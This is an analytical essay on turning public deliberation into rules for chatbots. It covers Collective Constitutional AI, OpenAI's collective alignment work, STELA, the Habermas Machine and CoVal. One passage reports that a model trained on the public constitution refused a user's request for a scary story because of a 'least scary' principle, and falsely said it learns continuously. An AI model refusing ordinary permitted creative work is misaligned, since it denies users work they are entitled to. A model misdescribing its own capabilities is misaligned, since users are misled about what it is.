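The clearest evidence that talking corrects mistakes comes from tasks with a right answer. Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2018), in *Cicero*, paired crowdworkers who had given different answers and let them argue by chat. In one task, workers decided whether a sentence showed that a person had lived in a certain place. Some of the rules weren't obvious. For example, a national official counts as living in her country, but a city official doesn't count as living in her city. Discussion raised the average worker's accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, while workers in a comparison group who only read a previously written counter-argument gained 6.8 points. In a word puzzle with seven to ten possible answers, discussion raised accuracy from 66.7% to 98.8%.

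The experiments were small, with 38 people discussing the first task, 12 in its comparison group and 12 doing the puzzle. The transcripts suggest why the method worked. In the first task, 79% of the changes of answer came from a persuasive argument and 18% from a better grasp of the rules. Misunderstanding the rules is the kind of operational failure that developers otherwise try to fix by retraining.

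Safety labels often have no correct answer to check against. Schaekermann and colleagues compared the question about where people lived with a more subjective one, whether an Amazon review was sarcastic. They put 316 crowdworkers in the United States into groups of three in which one member disagreed with the other two, though some groups shrank to two when a member dropped out. They counted a dispute as resolved only if everyone ended up with the same label.

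Across 308 discussions, groups were less likely to agree when members blamed the dispute on a vague definition, on contradictory evidence in the text, or on personal taste. In the fitted model, the odds of agreement were about 77% lower if everyone blamed the definition than if nobody did, and 88% lower if everyone blamed taste. This fits the distinction between mistakes, ambiguity and values. But members named the cause after the discussion, so some may have blamed taste because their group had failed to agree. The researchers also offered a bonus if the whole group chose the experts' answer, which gave members a reason to agree.

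Groups resolved disputes about sarcasm slightly more often than disputes about where someone lived, though the difference could be chance. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that discussion is useless for a whole subject just because the subject is considered subjective.

*Judgment Sieve* (2023) comes closer to safety work, because one of its two tasks was to rate the toxicity of online comments. Its method first estimates whether people are unsure about a case or disagree about it. Unclear cases get more context, and disputed ones go to a discussion, where participants write a guideline for similar cases instead of deciding a single case. Among the most uncertain tenth of the comments, ambiguity fell by 25.7% but disagreement by only 11.2%. In the other task, rating how similar two words are, disagreement fell by 22.2%. We would expect disagreement about toxicity to fall less if more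 of it were about values, but two tasks are too few to be sure.

Discussion sometimes improves the labelling scheme more than the labels people assign. In *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025), people who labelled language about autistic people understood their colleagues' views better after a group discussion. They then proposed a simpler set of labels because they had found the original distinctions hard to draw.

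### STELA

Discussion can also supply the rules themselves. In *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) held eight online focus groups with 44 people in the United States. Each group drew on one community: women, Latino people, African Americans or Southeast Asians. Experts on hate speech suggested themes, a language model wrote conversations around them, and the researchers picked examples that were neither plainly harmless nor plainly toxic. Participants rated the examples at home, discussed them for up to 90 minutes with a professional moderator, and rated them again in private.

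In one example, a software engineer from a rural part of Southeast Asia asks about scholarships, and the chatbot replies that the engineer is "no longer considered underprivileged". A participant said the chatbot should have admitted it couldn't judge this and sent the user to someone who could. Two of the researchers turned such comments into rules, including one that forbids a chatbot from assuming anything about a user's identity, preferences or intentions unless the user has stated it.

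They ended up with 38 rules, which they compared with the rules developers had written for three chatbots: Anthropic's Claude, DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2. The table shows how the rules were spread over some of the researchers' ten categories. A rule could belong to more than one category.

| Category | STELA | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 11% | 30% | 38% | 73% |
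| Impartial | 21% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Helpful | 19% | 5% | 17% | 7% |
| Humble | 13% | 5% | 4% | 0% |
| Respects rights | 0% | 11% | 0% | 13% |

The contrast between the communities' emphasis on fairness and the developers' emphasis on harm comes partly from the method, not just from what each group cares about. Participants discussed ambiguous remarks about their own communities, so they had little occasion to propose a rule about weapons. The categories also contribute to the contrast. A STELA rule against prejudice counted as "impartial", while the right to be free from discrimination, which Claude's rules mention, counted under "respects rights". Claude's rules therefore score zero on impartiality, although some of them cover much the same subject.

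The 38 rules also don't measure support, because participants didn't have to agree with one another and a rule was included if either researcher had noted it. The study had no comparison group that proposed rules without discussion, so it can't show what the discussion added. Its most useful product is probably the participants' reasons, which give a developer detail that a rating of 4 out of 7 would leave out. When a chatbot explained the shortage of African Americans in tech by their lack of access to computers, one participant called this "partly correct" but said that it ignored the poorer services that states give to Black schools.

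### The Habermas Machine

Groups that have talked still need someone to write down what they agree on. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, gave this job to a system of language models. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that people who reason together under ideal conditions will come to agree. It deals with one question in about 15 minutes:

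1. Each member of a group of about five privately writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One model drafts many possible group statements. Another predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule uses the predictions to select the most promising.
3. The members rank the selected statements and write criticisms of the winner.
4. The system drafts revised statements in light of the criticisms. The members rank these too, then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

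Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The mediators were ordinary participants with some training and the promise of a bonus, so the result doesn't show that the system outperforms professional mediators. People also preferred the revised statement to the original about two-thirds of the time.

Opinions moved slightly closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the percentage of group members on the larger side minus the percentage on the smaller, and it rose by about eight points. One person changing sides in a group of five moves this measure by 40 points, so the average effect equals one such change in every five discussions. Agreement didn't change in groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions. The paper's summary describes these people as having "directly exchanged views", but they never held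 a conversation. The experiment therefore shows that the whole procedure increases agreement more than reading and rating opinions does, but not whether it increases agreement more than talking would.

Minorities had more success shaping the statements than changing people's final opinions. They made up 29% of their groups on average, and their views had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, so the criticisms had an effect. But the majority gained members in 29–32% of discussions, and the minority in only 20–26%.

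The researchers also ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people who matched the British population on characteristics such as age, ethnicity and region. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making asylum easier rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit didn't change. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that groups shifted more in a given direction when the system's statements leaned further that way. This check is helpful, but a slant shared by every group's statements would be hard to detect with it.

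Two features limit what a developer can take from this. The researchers screened out questions likely to provoke offensive comments, which are a large part of what safety policies cover. The system also looks for statements people will endorse, and vague ones are easy to endorse. All 100 annotators might accept that "chatbots should respond thoughtfully to hateful remarks" and still split 65 to 35 on the evasive reply. A developer can test for this by asking people who endorsed a statement to apply it privately to ten real replies. If their labels still conflict, they agreed only on the wording.

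Critics object to making agreement the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites several who argue that optimising for agreement reduces deliberation from a legitimate process to a product. *Computation and Deliberation*, a reply to Tessler and colleagues in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic participation. Tessler and colleagues answer that a group statement can describe a range of opinions, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of a disagreement that persists. This is a good answer for public debate, but it helps a developer less, because a fair account of the disagreement over the evasive reply doesn't settle how the chatbot should respond.

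### Meta's Community Forums

Meta has consulted much larger groups with the help of Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which surveys people before and after they deliberate. The lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* covers a forum in which 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States considered what principles should guide chatbots. A forum in October 2024 dealt with AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025), one question was how agents should offer "proactive, personalized experiences". Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* describes a later forum with 503 people in India and the United States, in which Microsoft, PayPal, Cohere and other companies also took part.

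The headline results are mostly majority opinions. Social Media Today, for example, reported that most participants in each of the four countries thought AI had had a positive impact. Such results show what people believed after the discussion, but only a comparison with their earlier answers can show how the discussion affected their views. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) adds that unchanged opinions also deserve attention, since people kept them after hearing the counter-arguments.

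That is reasonable if the briefing contained the best counter-arguments. The total can also stay the same even though many people changed their minds. If 35 of 100 people object to a reply both before and after a discussion, they may be the same 35, or 15 may have dropped their objection while 15 others took it up. The organisers should therefore publish how many people moved in each direction. They also need a control group that answers both surveys without deliberating, because news can change opinions about AI between the surveys. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) includes such a comparison in its report on a November 2025 forum about AI glasses and other wearable devices.

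The forum's effect on policy is harder to trace. In *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, Meta's governance director, Broxmeyer (2024), presented the chatbot forum as feedback on the principles people want, and offered the results to other companies, researchers and governments. Meta doesn't have to act on feedback, but outsiders could judge a forum's influence if the company listed, for each result, the rule it had changed or its reason for changing none. The forum's questions are also more general than the decisions annotators make. Knowing that people want fair chatbots doesn't settle whether a chatbot may change the subject after a hateful remark, so a forum meant to guide a safety policy should include actual chatbot replies.

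### Making preferences easier to combine

Discussion may make people's opinions easier to combine by majority vote even if they still disagree afterwards. In the three-annotator majority cycle, Annotator 3 ranked the refusal first and the answer with a warning last. Suppose a discussion persuades her to judge the replies on one scale from permissive to strict, so she still ranks the refusal first but moves the answer with a warning to second. That answer then beats each alternative by two votes to one, although all three annotators still have different favourites.

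In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013), Christian List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean compared people's rankings before and after Deliberative Polls. They measured the largest share of participants whose rankings fitted a common scale. That share tended to rise, and it rose more on less prominent issues and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. Agreement about the best option didn't generally increase, so the shared scale was not just a by-product of consensus.

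This benefit applies only when people compare three or more replies or versions of a rule, because cycles cannot arise with fewer. The effect may also be weaker for hate speech, because it is a prominent issue.

A more serious objection is that the organisers may supply the scale. If the briefing asks how strict a chatbot should be, participants will sort the replies by strictness. Annotator 3, who preferred both extremes to the compromise, would then have no way to explain her ranking. The facilitator can reduce this risk by asking participants what is at stake before showing them anyone else's description of the choice.

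### Polarisation and pressure

The best-known warning about deliberation is *The Law of Group Polarization* (2002), by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. When most members of a group already lean one way, discussion tends to move the group further in that direction, because members hear more arguments for that side and want the others to think well of them. Sunstein, David Schkade and Reid Hastie tested this in Colorado in 2005. Liberals in Boulder and conservatives in Colorado Springs met in separate groups to discuss climate change and two other issues. Both sides became more extreme, and the views within each group became more alike, even in the answers members gave privately afterwards.

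Having people make their final judgments in private therefore doesn't prevent polarisation. Fishkin, who developed Deliberative Polling, replies that opinions in his polls don't consistently become more extreme. He points out that the polls mix people at random, use balanced briefings and trained moderators, and don't ask groups for a joint verdict. Tessler and colleagues note that research on citizens' assemblies has found that they can make opinions more polarised or more alike. The evidence suggests that a group's make-up and rules matter more than discussion itself.

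Mixed groups have a different problem, which is that some members have more say than others. The political scientist Lynn Sanders argued in *Against Deliberation* (1997) that people with more status speak more and carry more weight, whatever the quality of their arguments. The philosopher Iris Marion Young added that a preference for calm, general reasoning favours those who learned to talk that way, and that stories and emotional appeals can also convey what others need to know. For example, if a member of group B describes what it was like when bystanders said nothing, she has given a reason even if she never states a principle.

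Schaekermann and colleagues found that groups in which everyone wrote about the same amount were less likely to agree than groups in which one member wrote much more than another. The talkative members may have worn the others down, or difficult disputes may have led everyone to participate. Either way, a developer who rewarded facilitators for consensus might be rewarding them for lopsided discussions.

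Separate groups make it easier for a minority to speak, but they also increase the risk of polarisation. STELA kept its communities apart despite that risk, and Sunstein acknowledges that such groups can develop views that a mixed discussion would silence. A developer can have the members of group B first meet by themselves to work out their reasons, then join mixed groups where others can respond to those reasons.

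Random mixing isn't enough to protect a minority. If a developer divides the 100 annotators into 20 random groups of five, about two groups will have no objector to the evasive reply and about six will have only one. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments in the 1950s, people stood up to a mistaken majority far more often when they had a single ally. The developer already has everyone's first labels, so it can put two objectors in 15 of the groups and one in each of the other five. With groups of seven or eight, every objector could have at least one ally, but each person would have less time to speak.

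Moving towards the group can also turn a correct verdict into a wrong one. Suppose the policy blocks medical advice with more than a 10% risk of harm, and the true risk of one reply is 12%. Five annotators estimate the risk at 1%, 3%, 11%, 12% and 13%, so three of the five correctly vote to block it. They then hear each other's estimates, and each moves halfway to the average of 8%, giving 4.5%, 5.5%, 9.5%, 10% and 10.5%. The estimates are now closer to the truth on average, but only one annotator still votes to block. Facilitators can lower this risk by asking people to share their evidence but not their numbers, and the developer should look closely at any verdict that changes without a new argument.

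Whoever writes the briefing also influences the verdict. The briefing could accurately describe the evasive reply either as calming the situation or as letting hatred pass. The developer can have one person from each side approve the text. It can also give half the groups a second briefing by a different writer and compare the verdicts. If the verdict depends on the briefing, the discussion hasn't settled the question.

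The same test works for a model that facilitates deliberation. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) had some people prepare for a policy discussion with an AI system that helped them reflect. Discussion narrowed the gap between the most extreme members in every condition, and most in the groups that had prepared with the AI. Opinions moved in the same overall direction with and without the AI, which the researchers take as evidence that it didn't systematically steer people. The finding is reassuring about a slant towards one side, but it is weaker evidence about whether the AI makes everyone more moderate, which would also be a kind of influence.

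### Choosing cases for discussion

A panel can deliberate on dozens of cases but not on a million. Bergman and colleagues paid their 44 participants $150 each, or $6,600 in all. Each group rated six to nine examples, so even if no two groups shared an example, each one cost roughly $100, not counting the moderator, the experts and the researchers' time. At this price, a million labels would cost $100 million. Short chats between two crowdworkers are much cheaper, but in the experiment by Chen and colleagues they still took 225 seconds of a worker's time on average, compared with 14 seconds to read a counter-argument and reconsider.

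Most replies don't need discussion. Nearly everyone will reject instructions for making a nerve agent, and somebody can look up whether a reply names a real person. If annotators have misread the task or the rule is unclear, the developer should fix that first. Discussion is worth the time in cases like the evasive reply, where annotators still disagree after these checks, many similar replies depend on the outcome, and some people probably know things that others don't.

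Developers should choose cases for deliberation by checking where labels actually disagree, because annotators are poor at predicting what will be controversial. When Schaekermann and colleagues asked workers to predict disagreement, the workers scored 61% on the question about where people lived, compared with 50% for guessing. On sarcasm, they did no better than chance.

A panel's work applies to more cases if it writes guidance, as in *Judgment Sieve*, than if it settles single replies. For *HarmThoughts* (2026), a dataset about harmful steps in AI models' reasoning, eight people labelled 691 sentences, then reviewed their disagreements together and sharpened the definitions as a result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used their labels as examples to label the full set of 56,931 sentences, so people had discussed about 1% of the data. The model could repeat any error in that 1% thousands of times,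 so the developer should have the panel, including members who dissented from the guidance, check a random sample of the model's labels.

To save more, a developer might have AI agents deliberate on people's behalf. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) compares policies produced by people who deliberated directly, by agents that represented them, and by a single AI working alone. It also surveys participants on whether an agent should always defend their views or always learn and adapt. Neither setting is satisfactory, because an agent that only defends can't deliberate, and one that adapts may accept an argument that the person it represents would have rejected. The developer would have to check the agents' final positions against those of people who had been through the same discussion.

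Real deliberation has a similar gap between the people in the room and everybody else. Suppose the mixed groups persuade 20 of the 35 objectors that a chatbot may change the subject if it first says that it doesn't share the user's view. The other 15 still object, and millions of users have heard none of the arguments. Supporters of Deliberative Polling say the result shows what the public would think if it had the time and information. A user who has just watched a chatbot sidestep a hateful remark may not care what she would think if she were better informed. The developer can at least publish the reasons that changed people's minds, along with the objections of the 15, so that others can judge whether they would have been persuaded.

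## Turning public input into written rules

A public consultation produces votes, rankings and comments, which someone must then turn into rules that a model can follow. Anthropic and OpenAI have both done this and published enough detail for outsiders to trace some rules back to what people said. Anthropic asked Americans which principles a chatbot should follow, and OpenAI asked people in 19 countries to rank a chatbot's replies. In both cases, the organisers made many choices between collecting the answers and writing the rules, and some of those choices shaped the rules as much as the answers did.

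### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

In 2023, Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, to write a constitution from public input and train a model on it. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that the team recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population on age, gender, income and region. They admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and talked about it with friends or family, because pilots without this screen attracted spam. The participants therefore represented only Americans who already followed the subject.

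The participants used Polis, an online tool that shows people short statements and lets them agree, disagree or pass. Participants can write statements for others to vote on, but they can't reply to one another. In this version they had to cast 30 votes before adding a statement of their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each. The organisers then turned the results into a constitution:

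1. **Seeding.** Before anyone voted, the organisers supplied 21 statements as examples, since people in the pilots had been confused about what to write.
2. **Moderation.** They removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and statements they considered irrelevant, which left 275.
3. **Selection.** They kept the statements that had the most support across opinion groups.
4. **Rewriting.** They merged similar statements and turned each into an instruction for comparing two replies. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful."

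The process produced 75 principles. Moderation had removed about three-quarters of the statements, so the organisers rejected far more of them than the voters did. Most of the removals were probably harmless tidying, but some required judgment. The moderators dropped "The AI should report illegal activity" because a chatbot couldn't do that. Some chatbots can now send emails, so a developer who dropped the same statement today would be making a policy decision.

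The seed statements may also have mattered more than Huang and colleagues think. They think 21 examples are unlikely to have made much difference among 275 statements. Yet at least nine of the 21 reappear in the final constitution, either almost word for word or merged with similar ones, and the organisers had adapted five of those nine from Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants did vote for them. But Huang and colleagues found that the two constitutions shared roughly half their ideas, and part of that overlap was already in the seed statements before participants joined.

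Merging affected how much each idea counted. Anthropic's own constitution uses the word "harmless" six times, which gives the idea extra weight in training. The organisers merged the public's repetitions, so an idea that many people submitted could end up with the same weight as one that a single person submitted. They did this because some people may have repeated an idea without realising it was already among the existing statements.

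### Group-aware consensus

To select statements, the organisers used a score called group-aware consensus. Polis first places participants on a map so that people who vote alike are close together, and then divides the map into opinion groups. These groups come from voting patterns, not from age, race or gender. In this consultation there were two. The score of a statement s is

GAC(s) = P(agree | group 1, s) × P(agree | group 2, s) × …

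where each P is the estimated chance that a random member of that group agrees with the statement. If 95% of one group and 90% of the other agree, the score is 0.86. If 95% of one group and 40% of the other agree, it is only 0.38. The size of the groups makes no difference, so a group with a tenth of the participants can keep out a statement that everyone else supports. Passing also lowers the score. A statement that three-quarters of each group support and the rest skip gets 0.56, even though nobody opposes it.

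The cut-off was 0.723, which means about 85% support in each of two groups when support is equal. The organisers counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution and went down the ranked list of public statements until they had 95 ideas there too. They wanted the two constitutions to be comparable and worried that a text of a very different length might disrupt training. These are sensible reasons for an experiment, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that no true reference point exists. But the cut-off wasn't based on any view about how much agreement a rule needs, and if Anthropic's staff had written a shorter constitution, a public statement would have needed more support to become a rule.

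Chance probably decided whether some statements near the cut-off passed. The median score was 0.70, just below the cut-off, and the average statement received at most about 139 votes. Assuming the two groups were equal in size, the standard error of a score near 0.72 is about 0.05. A second consultation with the same method could easily have selected a somewhat different set of statements.

### Disputes that produce no rule

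Suppose the 100 annotators voted on how a chatbot should respond to a hateful remark, and Polis identified groups A and B as the two opinion groups. The first two rows use their original labels, and the last two are invented.

| Statement | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the subject is acceptable | 70% | 20% | 0.14 |
| Changing the subject is not acceptable | 30% | 80% | 0.24 |
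| The chatbot should say that it disagrees, then change the subject | 90% | 90% | 0.81 |
| The chatbot should not encourage hatred | 97% | 97% | 0.94 |

Neither of the first two statements becomes a rule. The one with 45% support overall scores higher than the one with 55%, because its support is less lopsided. After ten annotators correct their mistakes, the statement that had 55% support scores higher, at 0.22 against 0.14, but still neither becomes a rule.

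The third statement shows the method at its best. It finds a compromise that both groups accept, but only if somebody thinks of it and writes it down. The fourth passes easily but doesn't settle the annotators' dispute about silence. The real public constitution contains almost the same rule as the fourth: "Choose the response that least encourages hatred or bigotry." Another of its principles favours the response "least likely to judge and condemn users", which supports changing the subject. Huang and colleagues say they left such trade-offs to the model.

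The rejected statements show how much the method leaves unresolved. Some had little support, such as "AI should be an ordained minister" and "AI should not give advice". Others divided the groups, including one that the AI should put the common good above individual rights and another that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare. The final text includes instructions to encourage the common good and to respect human autonomy, but does not rank the two.

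Both of those divisive statements were seeds written by the organisers, who had marked eight seeds as potentially controversial, including ones on free speech, marginalised communities and support for democracy. Of those eight, only the seed against endorsing conspiracy theories has a close counterpart in the constitution. Huang and colleagues take the generally high scores as a sign of common ground that could cross partisan divides. That may be right, but a text that includes only what most people in both groups support will look consensual however deeply they disagree about the rest.

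A consensus filter lets a minority such as group B block a rule that would hurt its members, but group B can't obtain a rule that protects them unless most of group A wants it too. When no rule passes, the chatbot still has to answer the hateful remark, and its answer depends on the remaining principles and on the rest of its training, which the developer controls.

Huang and colleagues mention the alternative of keeping every statement and weighting it in training by its score. With the original labels, the strict rule would then guide about 63% of the comparisons in which one of the two opposing rules applied (0.24 ÷ 0.38). This would preserve the dispute, but the model would learn from contradictory instructions. It would be simpler to publish a second list of statements that one group strongly supports and the other rejects, and have a panel deliberate on them.

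### What the public constitution changed

The organisers trained two models using Constitutional AI. In this method, a model writes pairs of replies, an AI judge picks the reply that better fits a principle from the constitution, and the judge's choices train a reward model. The organisers used the public constitution for one model and Anthropic's, which the researchers call the standard constitution, for the other. They kept everything else the same, including the prompts and the human feedback on helpfulness.

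| Test | Public model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo points) | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness (Elo points) | 0 | 22 |

Elo points turn head-to-head choices by human raters into a score. A lead of 22 points means that raters chose the standard model's reply about 53% of the time, a difference that was only just statistically significant. (The paper's table labels this row "harmfulness", which would reverse the result, but the text discusses it as harmlessness.)

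The clearest difference was in social bias. The public model was less biased in all nine categories of BBQ, a test of whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question doesn't give enough information. The gap was comparatively large for disability, and the public constitution, unlike the standard one, has a principle about people with disabilities, so the wording probably mattered. This doesn't show that public authorship mattered, since the same principle might have worked just as well if an Anthropic employee had written it. The public contributed the idea of including it. Anthropic's model card for Claude 3 (2024) reports that the company added a principle on respect for disability rights to Claude's constitution because of this research.

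On questions from political opinion surveys, the public model's answers were two to three percentage points less similar to Americans' answers than the standard model's were, for every group from very liberal to very conservative. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public model more often declined to give opinions. So rules chosen by Americans made a model resemble Americans less, which is reasonable if people want an impartial chatbot rather than one that shares their politics. But when asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the standard model declined to take a view.

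Some principles had effects that their supporters are unlikely to have wanted. The constitution included "Choose the response that is least scary", and the public model refused a user's request for a very scary story about death. Participants were probably thinking of menacing chatbots, not ghost stories. Another principle favours the response that "most indicates learning from mistakes and improvement". When asked whether it could learn new things, the public model replied that it was designed to learn continuously, which was misleading because a model doesn't keep learning from its conversations. Participants voting on a one-line principle can't foresee such failures, though the failures may be rare in ordinary use, since the researchers chose prompts that would bring out differences.

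### Ranking replies instead of voting on principles

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes the company's first full attempt to change its Model Spec by asking people about particular replies. Earlier pilot studies had asked around 1,000 people to review model behaviour and propose rules. The full study involved about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could write in their own language, and they didn't have to read the Model Spec. Each person reviewed five to 20 invented prompts on which opinions might reasonably differ, ranked four replies to each, and explained the ranking.

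OpenAI then had a reasoning model, which it calls the Model Spec Ranker, rank the same replies according to the Model Spec. With GPT-5 Thinking as the ranker, people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time on average. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements clustered around the limits of acceptable speech: political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

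The 80% is hard to interpret. If it refers to pairs of replies, random guessing would get 50%. The ranker was also trained on human preferences, so it might agree with people fairly often even without the Model Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that this training probably influences how the ranker interprets the text. The company could measure this effect by running the ranker again with no document, or with one whose content is quite different. Only agreement above that baseline would be evidence about the Model Spec. An average also gives easy subjects where agreement was predictable, such as whether chatbots should be honest, as much influence as contested ones.

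OpenAI tried two methods of turning disagreements into new wording. In the automated method, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed changes to the text, and kept those that brought the ranker into closer agreement with the participants. In the other, a researcher read the participants' answers and drafted changes, and a model then checked whether the participants' written reasons supported each change. For example, the researcher noticed that participants wanted the chatbot to pick up on an indirect hint of suicide in one conversation, a preference the automated method missed. But a researcher can't read every answer in a much larger consultation.

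A weakness of the automated method is that it selects wording because one particular model applies it in the desired way, and another model or a person may apply it differently. OpenAI acknowledges that results depend on the model and that it never showed the final proposals to the participants. Showing them would have taken little effort. A participant who explained why she preferred one reply could say whether the proposed rule captures her reason.

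### What OpenAI adopted and refused

Staff weighed the proposals against existing safety policy, planned product changes, and risks the survey couldn't reveal. The company was more willing to clarify rules than to change principles, and it warned that changes to the most fundamental rules were the least likely to succeed.

One adopted change concerned political persuasion. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the announcement, the old text allowed general persuasive political content unless it exploited the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. The new text keeps that exception, specifies that the content must be for a broad or unspecified audience, and adds that the permission applies to any topic, party or politician. The change clears up an ambiguity but allows little that the old rule prohibited.

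OpenAI did not adopt two larger requests. Many participants wanted chatbots to write political content tailored to particular audiences, but the company refused because of the risk of targeting individuals on a huge scale. A large share also supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI agreed in principle but postponed the change, saying it needed more research and product work to do this responsibly. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) gives the same account of all three decisions.

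The refusal on political content points to a limit of the method. A participant who ranks four replies sees one user asking for one leaflet. OpenAI was worried about a campaign ordering a million leaflets, each adapted to its reader, which the ranking exercise doesn't cover. OpenAI also notes that people judged erotica without having to consider children's safety or emotional dependence on a chatbot. These are good reasons not to adopt the rankings as they stand, but also to go back to the same people, explain the risks and ask again, which would show whether the public and the company really disagreed.

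OpenAI has kept its refusal of tailored political content. The October version of its *Model Spec* (2025) prohibits using its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation, and its *Political campaigning restrictions* forbids individualised campaign messages even if a person reviews them before they are sent.

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an "adult mode" for ChatGPT that would allow erotica. The company first planned it for December and then delayed it more than once, Shrivastava reports in *OpenAI reportedly delays release of 'Adult mode' in ChatGPT again*. OpenAI later put the project on indefinite hold while it concentrated on products for businesses, according to Thubron in *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier*. In September 2026 there was still no launch date, and ChatGPT still restricted requests for erotica, as Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção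 de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) noted. The proposal had broad support among participants, and OpenAI said it agreed, but a year later nothing had changed for users, partly for commercial reasons. Judging a consultation by its effects therefore requires checking whether each proposal changed the product.

### CoVal

Rankings show which reply people prefer but not why. The same participants had also rated possible criteria for a good reply, and *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) released these ratings as a dataset. For each prompt, a participant scored six ready-made criteria, such as "present arguments for and against", from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). Participants could also write and score their own criteria. After cleaning, the dataset has 986 prompts and around 15,000 criteria.

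In one prompt, a manager says that women are too emotional for leadership and asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. On average, participants wanted the chatbot to state a clear moral objection to such discrimination, but also to keep a neutral tone and not scold the user. The full version of the dataset preserves both demands, which suggests that people may want the chatbot to object and still dislike being lectured.

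Hitzig and colleagues also made a short version, CoVal-core, which usually keeps four criteria per prompt. Language models merge similar criteria and select the ones with the highest average ratings that don't conflict, and people review the results. Under the short list for the manager's prompt, the chatbot should warn about the legal risks, challenge the stereotype, mention the business advantages of women in leadership, and not encourage advertisements aimed only at men. The list drops the moral objection and the neutral tone. The researchers acknowledge that the short version often reflects the biases of the participants' dominant perspectives, which follows from how they built it.

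The surviving criteria are also not always compatible. In one prompt, a parent wants help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. The short list for that prompt includes both a neutral tone that avoids personal opinions and a statement that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. A parent from a conservative religious family would hardly call that statement neutral. Whether the two criteria are compatible is a dispute about values, which the selection process settled by keeping both.

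The full version has its own way of losing disagreement once somebody turns it into a score. Each criterion that a reply meets contributes

average rating × (number of people who rated it)^¼

to the reply's total. Suppose 35 people rate "object to the hateful remark" at 8, and 65 rate it at −4. The average is 0.2, so the criterion hardly counts, although nobody was indifferent. The formula can also give individuals a great deal of influence. Only its author rates a written-in criterion, so one person who gives her own idea a 10 adds 10 to the score. A ready-made criterion that 16 people rate at 5 on average adds the same amount, because the fourth root of 16 is 2.

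The researchers tested whether the scores predict what people like. They recruited 982 people, 297 of them new to the project, to rank fresh replies to 140 of the prompts. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring reply in a pair a little over 60% of the time. The full version ordered 75% of pairs the same way as the crowd's overall ranking, and the short version 76%. Predicting the crowd's ranking is easier because individual differences cancel out. For example, if 60% of people prefer one reply, a score that favours it matches the crowd's preference even though 40% of people disagree.

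These results probably overstate somewhat how well the method works. For each prompt, people compared an earlier favourite with two rewritten versions, one of which the researchers had revised to meet more of the criteria. On the four original replies, which were more varied, the scores matched the crowd's order for only 61% of pairs with the full version of the criteria and 58% with the short one, even though the same people had written or rated the criteria. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, but the lower ones suggest that a list of reasons captures only part of why people prefer a reply. The researchers recommend CoVal mainly for diagnosing how models behave, and caution that training a model to maximise the score might produce long replies written to satisfy every criterion.

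### Principles against cases

A principle covers situations nobody has thought of, and anyone can read and criticise it. But people approve it without seeing its effects, as with the ghost story, and broad wording lets them agree while meaning different things. Judging specific cases shows people the consequences and exposes their disagreements, but each case covers only one situation, and whoever picks the cases decides which disagreements come up. OpenAI drew its prompts from sections of the Model Spec, so its survey was unlikely to uncover a subject missing from the document. Anthropic's participants could write whatever they liked, and they raised the needs of people with disabilities unprompted.

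Deriving a rule from cases is also difficult because several rules can fit the same judgments. Suppose most people prefer a reply that briefly disagrees with the hateful remark and then changes the subject. This preference fits a rule that the chatbot should always voice disagreement with hatred, a rule that it should do so only when the remark targets a whole group, and a rule that it should keep any criticism to one sentence. The rules lead to different replies when a user insults a former boss or asks for help with a racist character in a novel. The developer needs people's judgments on cases like these, because more cases of the original kind won't show which rule people prefer.

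A developer can use each method to check the other. It could first collect principles to learn which subjects matter to people, then write several cases for each principle, including some in which following it would be absurd or harmful. With 75 principles, ten cases each and 20 people per case, 1,000 participants would make 15 judgments each, about as many as OpenAI asked of its participants. A case about a scary story would have exposed the flaw in "least scary" before training began. Huang and colleagues suggest something similar, saying that they could have shown participants examples of model behaviour and pointing to research in which people judge particular cases.

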